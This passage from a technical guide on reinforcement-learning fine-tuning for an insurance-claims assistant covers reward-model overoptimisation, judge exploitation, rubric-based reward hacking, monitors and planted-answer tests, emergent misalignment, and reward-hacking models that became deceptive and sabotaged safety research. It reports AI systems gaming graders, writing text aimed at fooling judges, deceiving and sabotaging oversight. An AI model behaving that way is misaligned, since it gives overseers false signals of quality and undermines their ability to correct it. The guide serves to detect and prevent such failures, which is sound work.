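Here β is the KL coefficient. When β is large, the formula gives nearly the plain average of the scores, and when β is very small, it gives nearly the lowest score. The scoring has to be more cautious when the KL penalty restrains the policy less. Before using any of these rules, the insurer should put its reward models on the same scale with the same zero point. Otherwise, the lowest score may come from the model that scores everything low.

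Coste and colleagues tested ensembles of five reward models in a set-up like Gao's, but with a quarter of the labels deliberately wrong. Under best-of-n, ensembles improved the final true score by up to about 75% over a single reward model. Averaging the models' scores still led to overoptimisation, but taking the lowest score or penalising variance among the scores did not. Under PPO, these last two methods prevented overoptimisation when combined with a small KL coefficient of 0.01. Preventing it with a single reward model required a coefficient of 0.2, which also prevented much of the improvement. An ensemble of four or five reward models was enough.

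Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues at Google were less optimistic in *Helping or Herding?* (2023). They trained on real human preferences and found that ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. On Reddit summaries, best-of-n selection with a single reward model beat the starting model 85.3% of the time. The win rate rose to 87.3% with an ensemble of five reward models that differed only in their fine-tuning seed, and to 90% with five that also came from separately pretrained language models.

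Ensembles failed where all their members made the same mistake. When the researchers trained an assistant to be helpful, roughly 50% of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length under a reward for quality and lost many of their numbers under a reward for factual accuracy. Monteiro Paes and colleagues explain mathematically why ensembles don't correct such mistakes. Independent errors shrink with the square root of the number of members, so four members halve them, but errors that all members share don't shrink.

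The insurer can't pretrain five language models, but it could combine reward models built on different companies' open-weight models, or combine a reward model with a rubric. Five reward models that learned from the same handlers would still share the handlers' mistakes.

Pessimistic scoring can also work with a single reward model. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, trained a small network to predict the reward model's internal representation of typical responses. The network's prediction error is larger for unusual responses, and the method subtracts this error from the reward. The table shows the percentage of correct answers under best-of-n, both at the number of responses that gave the highest accuracy and at 512 responses.

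| Test | Reward only: best | Reward only: 512 | With penalty: best | With penalty: 512 | Penalty only: 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 79.3 | 71.5 | 82.6 | 81.1 | 80.3 |
| MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | 11.5 | 8.5 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 11.9 |
| BigBench-Hard (reasoning) | 17.3 | 1.7 | 18.5 | 11.0 | 22.1 |

The penalty greatly reduced the decline. But on the two harder tests, ignoring the reward and picking the most typical response worked better still, which means much of the benefit came from relying less on a poor reward model. The insurer has another reason to be cautious, because if its starting model writes long replies, the short ones it wants will look unusual and be penalized. It should train the small network on the same kinds of replies as the reward model, including short ones.

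### Reading a training log

In OpenAI's log from step 10 of 20, the average training reward is 0.42 and the average validation reward is 0.68. This difference is no cause for concern, because the two sets contain different questions. Training rewards from different steps also aren't comparable, since each step draws a new batch. OpenAI recommends the validation reward as the more stable measure.

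The validation reward is imprecise because, as the token counts in the log imply, it averages only 20 responses. If individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.3, the margin of error would be about 0.13, so a rise from 0.68 to 0.75 at the next check could easily be chance. The same counts imply that the grader scored 501 of 510 training responses. The insurer should look at any unscored replies, because a common formatting fault could be distorting the reward.

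In the log, the model's reasoning also averaged 3,330 tokens in training and 1,949 in validation. OpenAI notes that this average often changes drastically as a model learns to get the same reward with less reasoning or a higher reward with more. The log doesn't include KL divergence, which the insurer should record if it runs its own training.

When several graders contribute to the reward, their separate scores show where an improvement comes from. The next table is an invented log for the insurer. The validation reward is the average of the scores from a check for the right clause and a reward model for tone. The last column shows how often handlers preferred the checkpoint's reply to the starting model's on the 100 validation questions.

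| Step | Training reward | Validation reward | Clause | Tone | Words per reply | KL (nats) | Handlers prefer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 160 | 0 | – |
| 20 | 0.66 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.56 | 118 | 2 | 61% |
| 40 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.80 | 0.62 | 92 | 8 | 68% |
| 60 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 61 | 18 | 64% |
| 80 | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.79 | 0.77 | 38 | 32 | 52% |

The training reward dips at step 40, probably because the batch was hard. The validation reward rises throughout, but after step 40 all of the increase comes from the tone reward, while replies get much shorter. The tone reward model has apparently learned to score shorter replies higher. By step 80, the handlers hardly prefer the new replies to the old ones.

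### Choosing the checkpoint

If the insurer chose the checkpoint with the highest validation reward, it would pick step 80, the worst of the four trained checkpoints. Validation questions are new to the model, so they can show that it has memorised its training questions. But the same grader scores both sets, so validation reward can't reveal a flaw in the grader.

OpenAI's service keeps the three checkpoints with the highest validation rewards. In the insurer's example, with a check every ten steps, these would probably be steps 60, 70 and 80, and the best model would be gone. To avoid this, the insurer could pause the job regularly and test the current checkpoint, or save every checkpoint on its own hardware.

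The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) advises testing the final system with, among other things, human assessments that were not used in training. Handlers can also make these assessments during the run. Comparing 100 pairs of replies at two minutes each takes a little over three hours, so the insurer can do it at every fourth or fifth checkpoint. With 100 pairs, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points, so steps 40 and 60 are too close to tell apart. The insurer should choose step 40 because it has moved less far from the original model.

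On a platform with many jobs, software can make the same kind of decision. *EvalStop* (2026) stops a run when its scores on separate evaluations get worse, regardless of the reward. In simulations, 98% of the runs it flagged were overoptimising, and it wrongly flagged 1.5% of healthy ones. Stopping every run at a fixed point produced far more false alarms, and waiting for the training loss to level off missed many more of the bad runs. The researchers haven't yet tried the method on logs from real training. The method also depends on evaluations that the reward's flaws don't affect, which for the insurer means questions that handlers have answered themselves.

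## Detecting a model that games the reward

If the reward keeps rising but handlers stop preferring the new replies, the insurer has to find out why. The usual cause is *reward hacking*, in which a model scores well by exploiting flaws in the grader or gaps in its criteria instead of doing the task well. The model doesn't have to intend this, because training reinforces whatever scores well, including a phrase that happens to mislead the grader.

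The fault can lie with the judge model, which may credit a reply with something it doesn't contain, such as a date for the next step. It can also lie with the criteria. If none of them mentions phone numbers, a judge can apply them all correctly and still give full marks to a reply with an invented phone number. The insurer should find out which fault it has before paying for a stronger judge model, which would notice the missing date but not the invented number.

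### What a weak judge does to training

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, a May 2026 study from the data company Scale AI, measures the two faults separately. The researchers used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on about 12,500 medical questions and, in separate runs, on about 19,800 science questions. Each question had its own rubric, and one judge model supplied the reward. A panel of three stronger models from different companies (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) also graded replies at intervals, but their grades did not affect training. Because the panel and the training judge applied the same rubrics to the same replies, any difference in scores came from the judges.

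The researchers ran training twice in each subject, once with a weak judge and once with a strong one. The weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of scientific ones. The strong judge, GPT-OSS-120B, agreed on 92% in both subjects.

Every 25 steps, the researchers listed the criteria that the training judge now passed but had failed at the previous check. The *exploitation rate* is the share of these new passes, weighted by the criteria's importance, that all three panel judges reject. If the insurer's judge newly passes 40 equally weighted criteria and all three panel judges reject 10 of them, the exploitation rate is 25%. The measure is cautious because it doesn't count passes that only two panel judges reject.

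| Subject | Weak judge, first check | Weak judge, end of training | Strong judge, throughout |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 39% | 65% | 15–21% |
| Science | 63% | 75% | 19–28% |

With the strong judge, the rate had no upward trend. With the weak judge, it was already high at the first check, when the model had had little time to learn tricks, so ordinary judging error accounted for much of it. The later rise could reflect either more false passes or fewer real improvements, because the rate is the share of new passes that are false.

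Quality did suffer on an outside test, HealthBench. The medical model trained with the weak judge improved from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then slipped to 27.7% by step 450. The paper says this model lost 25% of its gain, but the listed scores give about 19%. The model trained with the strong judge reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that level.

Using a larger language model did not help. When the researchers repeated the weak-judge medical run with models of 14 and 32 billion parameters, the exploitation rate again started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

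The evidence for the strong judge's remaining errors is weaker. On a separate set of answers marked by medical and scientific experts, GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did, so some of the new passes that the panel rejected may have been correct. The researchers also ran each setting only once.

### Three errors that judges repeat

The four runs produced 53,447 wrong passes. The researchers had a language model describe why each one happened, without mentioning its subject, and sorted the descriptions into three groups. The table gives each group's share, with an invented example of an insurer's reply that a judge might wrongly pass.

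| Error | Share | Criterion | Reply that wrongly passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partly met criterion | 36.0% | Gives the next step and its date | "A claims handler will phone you." |
| Unstated content | 34.6% | States what clause 4.2 covers | "Clause 4.2 applies to your burst pipe." |
| Loose topical match | 29.4% | Cites clause 4.2, on escape of water | "Your policy has a section on water damage." |

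The phone call has no date. The reply about the burst pipe never explains what the clause covers, but a judge that knows what such clauses usually say can fill in the missing explanation. The last reply is on the right topic but cites no clause.

The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions, and those proportions hardly changed during training. The insurer can therefore guard against all three types before it chooses a judge.

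Splitting "gives the next step and its date" into two criteria removes the most common error, in which a judge accepts one half of a double requirement, and which made up 32.9% of the wrong passes. To keep the judge from crediting unstated content, the insurer can borrow an instruction from *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* (2026) to credit only what the response states. A response then gets no credit for merely addressing the topic or restating the request. Comparing clause numbers in code prevents the loose match.

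### When the judge is right and the reply is worse

The study's other main result is more troubling because it suggests that using a better judge may not solve the problem. The researchers had the panel compare replies from the medical model trained with the strong judge to replies from the original model. The three panel judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when they had the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when they didn't.

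The panel also rated the replies from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

Only completeness improved. The average reply grew from 2,086 characters to 5,778.

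The rubrics probably explain this. In a sample of 500 questions, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that reward a reply for containing something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading. Another 8.6% went to criteria about correctness or things to avoid, so an extra sentence could easily gain points and rarely lost any. During training, the replies went from meeting 27.6% of the "contains" criteria to meeting 42.5%, while the share of correctness and avoidance criteria they met fell slightly, from 51.6% to 49.6%.

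Replies that met more of the "contains" criteria made more factual claims. About the same proportion of those claims were wrong, so these replies contained more wrong claims in total, and a policyholder might act on any one of them.

The evidence has limits. The judges working without a rubric were also language models, and their instructions to rank a short, accurate reply above a long list with several errors favoured the original model. On HealthBench's questions, the trained model's overall rating fell by only 0.24 points. The researchers did not retrain with rebalanced rubrics, so they have not shown that the imbalance caused the decline. But all three judges agreed on the direction of the change, and in science the model trained with the strong judge also lost to its original version more often than it won.

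A stronger judge reduced the damage. In a comparison of all four runs, the overall rating in medicine fell by 2.26 points after training with the weak judge and by 0.95 with the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

The insurer's rubric is better balanced, with about 45% of its weight on correctness, the word limit and the ban on promises. But its only criterion for correctness concerns what the clause covers. A reply could explain the clause perfectly, state the wrong excess (the part of a claim that the customer pays) and lose no points. A criterion that every figure, date and contact detail must match the policy or the claim file would penalize such errors.

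### A warning sign in the model's own probabilities

Running three of the strongest available models at every checkpoint is expensive, so the Scale AI researchers looked for a sign of reward gaming that requires no judge. They found one, which they call the *self-internalization gap*, in the probabilities that the policy assigns to text.

To calculate it, they put the rubric into the model's prompt and generated ten replies to each of 300 questions. For each reply, they computed the average log probability per token without the rubric in the prompt and subtracted the average with it. If the averages are −0.9 without the rubric and −0.6 with it, the gap is −0.3. The gap is negative because replies generated with the rubric are less probable without it. If the gap later shrinks to −0.1, the model has learned to write much as it would with the rubric in its prompt. If the gap stops shrinking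 or widens while the reward still rises, the model is probably increasing its reward in some other way.

In all four runs, the correlation between the gap and the panel's score was between 0.91 and 0.97, and the gap came closest to zero within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. The training judge's reward always peaked at the last checkpoint or the one before it, so it provided no reason to stop early.

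In the weak-judge medical runs, choosing the checkpoint by the gap lost at most 0.13 points of the panel's score out of 100, for all three model sizes. Choosing it by the training reward lost 0.45 to 1.81 points. The gap was an accurate sign, but using it could improve the score only slightly in these runs.

It also cannot detect criteria missing from the rubric, because it measures how closely the model's behaviour matches the rubric. In the medical run with the strong judge, the gap kept closing to the end of training, even though the panel preferred the original model's replies once the panel no longer had the rubric. The insurer would also need access to token probabilities, which are simplest to get by running an open-weight model on its own hardware.

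### Length, flattery and text aimed at the judge

Rewards that don't use rubrics have similar weaknesses. *Revealing Behavioral Plasticity in Large Language Models* (2026), which used a judge to compare each response with a known answer, warns that less capable judges may pass very long responses that are wrong. Learned rewards can also encourage stock phrases. In *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026), one small model came to open nearly all its responses with "Unfortunately", whatever their content.

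A length penalty can discourage padding. *Recursive Reward Improvement via Adversarial Meta-Prompt Evolution* subtracts 0.0147 from the reward for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. At that rate, an average reply from the strong-judge medical run would have lost 0.11, most of the 0.135 rise in the panel's rubric score. The insurer's word limit also discourages padding, provided that its tone reward doesn't make replies too short.

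Flattery works on people as well as on judge models, as OpenAI found when it added users' thumbs-up ratings to GPT-4o's reward in 2025. This kind of reward hacking is hard to study in real training because a judge can have many unknown biases at once. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) therefore introduced one known bias at a time. They trained Qwen3-4B on a judge's rubric score plus a bonus of 0.5 whenever a reply had a chosen feature, such as self-praise, a blessing, certain words or a set format.

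The model learned to exploit six of the eight planted biases. In medical replies, it started using blessings by about step 68 but self-praise only around step 460. Wang and colleagues found that features that already tended to appear in good replies spread sooner, because training reinforced them along with the good content. By that logic, if an insurer's judge overrated courteous closing lines, the model would learn to exploit this early, because good replies to policyholders often end courteously.

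Training with the bonus for self-praise lowered the model's score on an instruction-following test from 31.7% to 23.7%, while the same training without the bonus raised it to 33.3%. With the bonus, the model's score on Arena-Hard, a general benchmark, barely changed, so relying on that kind of benchmark would have meant missing the problem.

A model can also learn to write text aimed at the judge, such as a bare assurance that its answer is correct. Lyu, Zhao and Qin studied this in *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026), using mathematics problems and judges that compared answers with a reference. They could predict which trick a model would exploit first by multiplying how often the model already produced the trick by how often the judge accepted it.

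Suppose the insurer's judge accepts one trick 90% of the time, but the model produces it in only 1 of 1,000 replies. The judge accepts a second trick 30% of the time, and the model produces it in 1 of 50 replies. Over 1,000 replies, the first trick earns a reward about once and the second about six times, so the second should spread first. In the 12 main runs where exploitation occurred, multiplying each trick's acceptance rate by its frequency identified the trick that spread first every time. The acceptance rate alone identified it in 6 runs.

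A judge's accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether it would be exploited. Of two related judges, the more accurate one was exploited in all three runs on hard problems, while the less accurate one was exploited in one. Exploitation occurred only on hard problems, where a reply that fools the judge may be the only one in its group to earn a reward, which gives it a large advantage.

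Lyu and colleagues had to mix these tricks into the model's fine-tuning examples to get it to exploit the reward. Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the untouched model contained a trick, and three runs from a starting model without planted tricks showed no exploitation in 300 steps. The insurer is therefore more likely to see padding and flattery than messages to the judge, unless its training data contains such messages.

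### Using a second judge

The insurer's first precaution is to use a second judge, which comes from a different model family and never supplies the reward. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they had both GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade the models' answers to a separate set of questions. Sonnet cost 20 times as much per token, which was affordable for occasional checks but not for grading every training reply.

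On medical questions, both judges' scores rose at first. Sonnet's peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while GPT-4o-mini's kept rising to 72%. The size of the gap proves little, since one judge may be stricter. But a fixed difference in strictness would lower the whole curve equally, so it can't explain why one score fell while the other rose. The insurer should look at the direction of the two scores and ignore the gap between them.

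The second judge should grade the validation replies against the rubric. Separately, it should compare them with the starting model's replies without seeing the rubric. Together, the two results indicate what the fault is.

| Training judge, with rubric | Second judge, with rubric | Second judge, without rubric | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Rises | Prefers new replies | Real improvement |
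| Rises | Flat or falls | Prefers old replies | The training judge credits things that aren't there |
| Rises | Rises | Prefers old replies | The rubric leaves something out |

The insurer can also ask judges about gaming directly. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) gives its judges a description of how the evaluator works and a list of ways to manipulate it, then asks them to score gaming from 0 to 10. Different judges use different parts of the scale, so the paper sets a separate threshold for each judge and task.

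A second judge won't catch the first judge's errors if it makes the same ones. It also has no information about the insurer's business, so it could approve a reply that cites a clause the insurer withdrew last year.

### Reading replies by hand

Claims handlers can catch that withdrawn clause and notice faults that nobody thought to list. They should read replies to the same question from several checkpoints side by side, because a habit that looks harmless in one reply becomes obvious when it appears in all the later ones.

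Wang and colleagues' results support this. They built an AI agent that reads training logs and compares early replies with late ones to estimate when gaming began. It detected all six cases of exploitation, and its best version's estimates were off by a total of 11 steps from the onset ranges the researchers had identified. Two simpler monitors that judged each step separately missed three of the six. All six runs contained a planted bias, so the comparison doesn't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm.

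Half of the handlers' sample should come from the highest-scoring replies, where gaming is most likely, and the other half should be random. A small sample can miss rare faults. If 5% of replies have a fault, a random sample of 20 will miss it 36% of the time, and a random sample of 60 about 5% of the time. Handlers also need to look up each clause and figure, since a fluent reply with the wrong excess is easy to approve.

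### Planting bad answers

The insurer can test its grader before training by writing replies that should fail and counting how many pass. Yu and colleagues used 1,000 deliberately bad answers, 250 of each of four kinds. The table shows how often their grader wrongly gave credit when the correct answer was hidden, as in its normal set-up, and when it was visible.

| Planted answer | Correct answer hidden | Correct answer visible |
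|---|---|---|
| Discusses the problem but never commits to an answer | 11.5% | 15.7% |
| Irrelevant | 1.5% | 1.9% |
| Plausible but wrong | 5.6% | 7.5% |
| Written to fool the grader | 18.0% | 22.4% |

For the insurer, an answer that never commits would be a reply that mentions clauses 4.1, 4.2 and 4.3 without saying which one applies. Fifty planted replies of each kind would be a reasonable start, although a grader that rejects all 50 could still accept up to about 6% of such replies. The insurer should also read a few hundred replies from its starting model to see which faults occur naturally. Following Lyu and colleagues, it should first fix the faults that are both common and often accepted.

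Bad answers can test the rubric as well as the judge. *RubricArmor* has one model write a response that meets every criterion but is still poor, and a separate judge confirms the defect. In one example, a response names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. It still gets full marks because the rubric checks only the name of the capital. Another model then revises the rubric. Over several rounds, this raised the rubrics' accuracy at picking the better of two responses from 70.1% to 77.1%. Policies trained with the revised rubrics also did best in 13 of 15 comparisons.

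When a question has no definite answer, a rubric can score an unsupported answer above an honest one. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (Qin, Xie and colleagues, 2026), 11 language models wrote rubrics for questions that the supplied evidence could not settle. One question asked for the exact probability that a drug prevents COVID-19, although the evidence included no prevention trials. A model-written rubric treated the lack of trials as a probability of zero, so an answer of "0.0%" scored 100 out of 100 and an honest answer scored 36.

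A strong model that could read the rubrics exploited them on 8% to 26% of questions, depending on which model wrote the rubrics. On a harder set of 45 questions, the lowest rate for model-written rubrics was 36%. Rubrics based on an explicit list of permitted and prohibited claims were never exploited on that set. The insurer faces the same kind of question whenever a policyholder demands a yes or no before anyone has assessed the claim. Its planted answers should include a confident "yes" and a confident "no", and both should fail.

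Measured rates like these depend heavily on the checker. Qin and colleagues kept the rubrics, answers and scores the same and changed only the model that judged whether an answer was dishonest. The exploitation rate on the 45 questions was 33%, 76% or 67%, depending on the model. The insurer should use the same checker when it compares two versions of its grader, and have handlers decide the disputed cases.

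Planted answers only test for known tricks. A policy in training tries thousands of variations and may find a trick that the insurer's staff and their attacking model both missed.

### Revising the rubric during training

When one of these checks reveals a fault, the insurer should pause the run and change the grader. Jia and colleagues designed their system so experts can study its failures and edit the written principles without retraining the judge. Before resuming, the insurer should confirm that the faulty reply now loses points and that good replies still pass. It should also regrade the earlier checkpoints, because scores under the old and new rubrics aren't comparable.

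After adding a criterion against flattery, the insurer may need to resume training from an earlier checkpoint. If every reply in a group already ends with the same flattering line, the new criterion lowers all their scores equally and leaves the advantages unchanged. At a checkpoint where some replies still lack the line, the criterion lowers only the scores of the replies that have it, so training can discourage the flattery.

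Blocking one trick can also lead the model to another. Lyu and colleagues repeated four runs with a rule that rejected one trick, and in all four the model exploited a different one. In two of the runs, the rule blocked the trick that the model had originally exploited first, but this delayed exploitation by only 10 and 20 steps. After each revision, the insurer should run the planted answers again and read a fresh sample of replies.

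Yang and colleagues tried to reduce the reward from tricks without identifying them. At each step, their method drops a random 30% to 50% of each rubric's criteria, the same ones for every reply in a group. A trick that satisfies one vague criterion, such as "well organised", then earns a reward only some of the time. Late in training, dropping half the criteria raised the average score Sonnet gave the 8-billion-parameter model from 28.2% to 30.1% in medicine and from 50.4% to 57.4% in science.

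The best scores during training were much closer, at 31.2% and 31.5% in medicine and 67.5% and 69.8% in science. The method therefore helps mainly when training runs too long, and the insurer could get most of the benefit by stopping at the right checkpoint. If the insurer uses the method, it should exempt its prohibitions from changes to the rubric, as with any rubric that changes during training.

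## Checking safety and general ability after training

The insurer now has a checkpoint that its handlers prefer on insurance questions. The model trained only on those questions, but policyholders will also ask it for medical advice, write to it in distress, or try to get help with a false claim. The insurer never scored replies to messages like these, so it doesn't know how training has changed them.

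### How training changes behaviour that nobody scored

One cause is drift. A language model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so an update that shortens replies about burst pipes also slightly alters replies to a request for help with fraud. The usual KL penalty doesn't prevent this, because the training code calculates it only on the training prompts. Refusals on other prompts can therefore weaken without changing the reward or the penalty.

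The other cause is generalisation. The parameter changes that make one kind of reply more probable may also strengthen a much broader habit. Suppose the insurer's judge often passes confident but unsupported statements about what a policy covers. Training will reinforce them, and the model may then make confident, unsupported statements about medicines too.

Drift should grow as the model moves further from its starting point, whatever the grader rewards, so a more accurate grader does little to prevent it. A more accurate grader does reduce the risk of generalised habits, because these depend on what the grader rewards.

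### Harmless data and weaker refusals

*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (Qi, Zeng and colleagues, 2023) showed that Llama-2-7B-Chat and GPT-3.5 Turbo both became less safe after fine-tuning on ordinary public datasets of instructions and answers, such as Alpaca and Dolly. The effect was smaller than after training on harmful examples. To measure safety, the researchers gave the models 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories taken from Meta's and OpenAI's usage policies, and GPT-4 rated the responses for harm.

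Qi and colleagues suggest that the models may have forgotten some of their safety training, or that examples that are always helpful may have made them less likely to refuse. The result shows that harmless data can weaken refusals. But both models are now old and learned by imitating example answers, so the result is little evidence of how much refusals weaken when a model is trained on a reward.

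### Narrow bad training and broad misconduct

Fine-tuning a model on one task can also affect its behaviour on unrelated subjects. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment, first reported in 2025, in which researchers fine-tuned models to write computer code with security flaws. The models then behaved badly on subjects unrelated to code, and some produced claims that humans should be enslaved. Researchers call this *emergent misalignment*.

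The meaning of the examples seems to matter more than the code itself. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that the misalignment did not appear when the models trained on secure code, or on insecure code presented as educational material.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), using bad advice on health, law, personal finance, car maintenance and other subjects. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in each run and tested it on 44 unrelated prompts. A model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank when a user asked for quick ways to make money. Fine-tuning on correct advice did not have this effect. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice, which is a risk for an insurer whose judge misses plausible errors.

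The same researchers also trained the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning, using a grader that rewarded inaccurate answers. This too caused broad misalignment, so a custom reward can cause the problem even when the model sees no examples of bad answers and receives only scores for its own.

The researchers traced the effect to patterns of activity inside GPT-4o that correspond to characters, including one they call a "toxic persona". Strengthening that pattern made the original model misbehave, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. They argue that the model learned many characters from its original training text, and that rewarding wrong advice strengthens a character who would give it, which also brings out that character's other behaviour.

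A few mistakes in the training data are unlikely to cause misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect examples, misalignment appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. However, the toxic pattern was already more active with 5% bad examples, when behavioural tests did not yet detect any misalignment.

Tests can also miss misalignment if they use the wrong kind of prompt. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B, a model that accepts images, on faces paired with racist remarks. A judge scored its responses to unrelated questions from 0 to 100 for misalignment, and only the worst of three responses to each question counted. The table shows the results for a small and a large adjustment to the model's parameters.

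| Size of adjustment | Questions in text only | Questions with images |
|---|---|---|
| Small (rank 8) | 1.2 | 39.1 |
| Large (rank 128) | 41.2 | 70.7 |

Text-only tests would have missed the problem in the first model. If policyholders can send photographs of damage, the insurer needs to include photographs in its safety tests. The training data was deliberately offensive, though, so these scores don't indicate how much an ordinary business dataset would harm a model.

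### Models that learned to cheat

An insurer might accidentally reward a model for cheating. In November 2025, researchers at Anthropic reported on models they had trained on coding tasks that a model could pass by cheating. As Jose and Stastny (2026) recount in *Shallow Beliefs*, the models that learned to cheat also reasoned about harmful goals, cooperated with malicious users and sabotaged safety research.

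Anthropic found three remedies that worked. One was to prevent the cheating, and another was to make the model's safety training more varied. The third was *inoculation prompting*, which means telling the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this exercise. The model still learns to cheat, but the cheating doesn't lead to other misbehavior, probably because cheating with permission isn't disobedience, so training doesn't reinforce a general tendency to defy instructions. According to Jose and Stastny, inoculation prompting was the most reliable remedy.

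Jose and Stastny reproduced the main result with the open-weight model Llama-3.3-70B. They trained it with GRPO on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, and hinted in the prompt at ways to cheat. They measured misalignment by averaging ten scores, eight from an automated auditor's conversations with the model and two from staged situations. In one of these situations, a trading assistant could gain influence by framing a colleague for breaking the rules.

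Misalignment rose as the models began to cheat, but not in runs where they never learned to cheat. Models trained with an inoculation prompt had about the same misalignment scores as models that never cheated. Fixing the flaws in the tests also kept misalignment down.

The researchers then tried to provide the same protection before the model learned to cheat, by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that described cheating as a useful way to find flaws. Its answers then described cheating favorably, even when challenged. But once it had learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for cheating models that had not trained on the documents. A model's stated values can therefore be a poor guide to its behavior after further training.

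Not every model that cheats misbehaves broadly. Wang and colleagues trained a model to cheat on real coding tasks, and it scored 0% on their main misalignment test, but it became more deceptive, invented more facts and sabotaged oversight more often. Other teams that trained open-weight models to cheat in 2026 saw inconsistent misalignment or almost none. Jose and Stastny note that one of these teams found no measurable benefit from inoculation prompting.

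For the insurer, fixing the grader is better than using an inoculation prompt, because an inoculated model still cheats, and the prompt can make it learn to cheat sooner. The prompt could be a second precaution against flaws the insurer hasn't found. If a checkpoint did exploit the grader, the insurer should test that checkpoint for deception in general, even after fixing the flaw it exploited.

### Rewards that left safety largely intact

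Other experiments are more reassuring. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025), by researchers at Duke University and Amazon, examined training that rewards correct answers in mathematics and programming. It begins with a formula for how this training affects safety.

Let w be the factor e^(reward/β) from the exact solution of the training objective. If s is 1 for a safe reply and 0 for an unsafe one, then

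change in the share of safe replies = covariance of s and w / average of w

with both quantities calculated over the starting model's replies. If safe and unsafe replies earn the same rewards, the covariance is zero and the share of safe replies stays the same. If unsafe replies tend to score higher, the share falls.

Suppose a policyholder reports a broken boiler and a smell of gas. A safe reply tells them to leave the house, but the insurer's rubric doesn't mention this. Half the starting model's replies score 1 and half score 0, and β is 0.5, so w is 7.4 for the high-scoring replies and 1 for the low-scoring ones. If 90% of the replies in each half are safe, training leaves the overall share of safe replies at 90%. But short replies score better and are more likely to leave out the warning. If only 80% of the high-scoring replies are safe and 100% of the low-scoring ones are, training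 lowers the overall share from 90% to 82%.

The paper also proves a limit on the change when rewards and safety are related, but the limit can be too loose to be useful. For example, it is 100 percentage points if the starting model succeeds half the time and β is very small, as β was in the researchers' own training. The formula also treats each prompt separately, so in theory a prompt with no reward keeps its original replies. In a real model, training on other prompts can still change those replies through the shared parameters.

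The experiments compared six models before and after training on a reward, using about 1,400 harmful requests from five collections. On average, the models' harmfulness score fell by 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 4, and the share of harmful responses fell by 3.2 percentage points. For two models that other teams had trained on example answers, the score rose by 0.83 and the share rose by 25 percentage points.

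The averages don't show some losses, because the biggest improvements came from a mathematics model that was very unsafe to begin with. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses for the models that started as general assistants.

| Starting model | Further training | BeaverTails (1,000 requests) | Physical safety (100 requests) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | None | 14.3 | 27.0 |
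| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reward, programming | 14.9 | 28.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Reward, mathematics | 17.1 | 34.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | None | 9.9 | 16.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Reward, mathematics | 15.7 | 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Example answers (OpenThinker) | 27.5 | 35.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Example answers (s1.1) | 50.3 | 29.0 |

Four of the six reward-trained models gave more harmful responses on BeaverTails than before training, and the 32B model's rise from 9.9% to 15.7% is too large to be chance. Cho and colleagues' conclusion that safety was unaffected is therefore too strong, though they are right that training with rewards did much less damage than training on example answers. The two kinds of model were also trained on different data, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the method from that of the data.

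### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) makes a more controlled comparison between supervised fine-tuning and GRPO with a right-or-wrong reward. The researchers taught Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct mathematics, science questions and software tool use. For each task, they used the same prompts for both methods and trained dozens of models with different settings. They then tested the models' earlier abilities, including general knowledge, common sense, following instructions and programming, on six benchmarks.

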